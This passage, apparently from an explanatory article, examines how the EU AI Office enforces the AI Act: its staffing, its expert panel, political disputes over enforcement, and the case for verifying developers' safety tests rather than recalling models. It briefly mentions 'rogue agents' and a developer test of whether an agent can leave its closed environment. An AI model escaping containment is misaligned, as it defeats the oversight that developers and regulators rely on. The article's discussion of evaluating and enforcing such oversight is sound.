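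The unit has forty people, little more than one for each model that Epoch AI had found above the compute threshold by mid-2025. They have to read the providers' safety reports, deal with incidents and prepare evaluations. One serious evaluation of an agent could occupy several specialists for weeks, especially if the developer disputes the result.

On 1 June the Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 outside experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing, and it can hire independent evaluators. The panel's members have other jobs, mostly in academia, so they can advise the AI Office on what to investigate but cannot replace permanent staff who follow the same company from one model to the next.

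A much larger unit at the AI Office could check a sample of the claims in providers' reports, though it still could not watch every test in every laboratory. A company that expects its claims to be checked has more reason to write carefully, so the number of evaluations the AI Office can carry out is a better measure of its strength than the maximum fine.

### The dispute over how hard to enforce

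Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. A Commission spokesperson replied in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, although the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of development.

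Members of the European Parliament are less satisfied. Axel Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. His criticism carries some weight because he belongs to von der Leyen's party. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies, but not a ban on research.

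The open letter from civil society groups, members of the Parliament and researchers goes further, urging the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, to ensure full enforcement. It calls for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims and to follow the information requests with stronger steps, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

Pressure against stricter regulation comes mainly from concern about Europe's economy and its relations with the United States. According to the *New York Times*, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the costs if other countries did not follow. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US government opposes international AI rules because it thinks they would hold back innovation, but she argues that good regulation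 creates the trust that innovation depends on.

The concern about competitiveness is more convincing for some measures than for others. A recall would affect many companies that did nothing wrong. If the Commission recalled the model behind the hiring tool, it would also disable the exam-grading tool and the advertising agency's software, unless their makers could switch to another model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to prepare for one by making their products easy to move to a different supplier. The harm to customers also makes a recall a less credible threat against a model that thousands of European businesses use.

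Verification costs the economy much less. European customers lose nothing while the AI Office repeats a developer's test of whether an agent can leave its closed environment. The developer has to provide access and staff time, but the companies concerned are among the richest in the industry. The open letter argues that such measures would even benefit European companies. That is plausible for companies that build on other people's models and cannot inspect them, though a European developer trying to catch up with the leaders might disagree.

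Verification would also help with the disputed cases. The Commission can test a company's released models without first settling the status of every unreleased one. Article 92 already lets it investigate systemic risks in models on the market, so it does not need new legislation. The main obstacles are a lack of staff and political support, both of which Benifei named.

The Commission is also looking for partners abroad, because the incidents often cross borders. It has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's summary of a November article in the *Financial Times*, EU officials hoped the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would make a global agreement more likely. Von der Leyen expected such talks to take time. An agreement could cover tests in American laboratories that the AI Act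 may not reach. The Commission can pursue the requests it has already sent to OpenAI and Anthropic without one.
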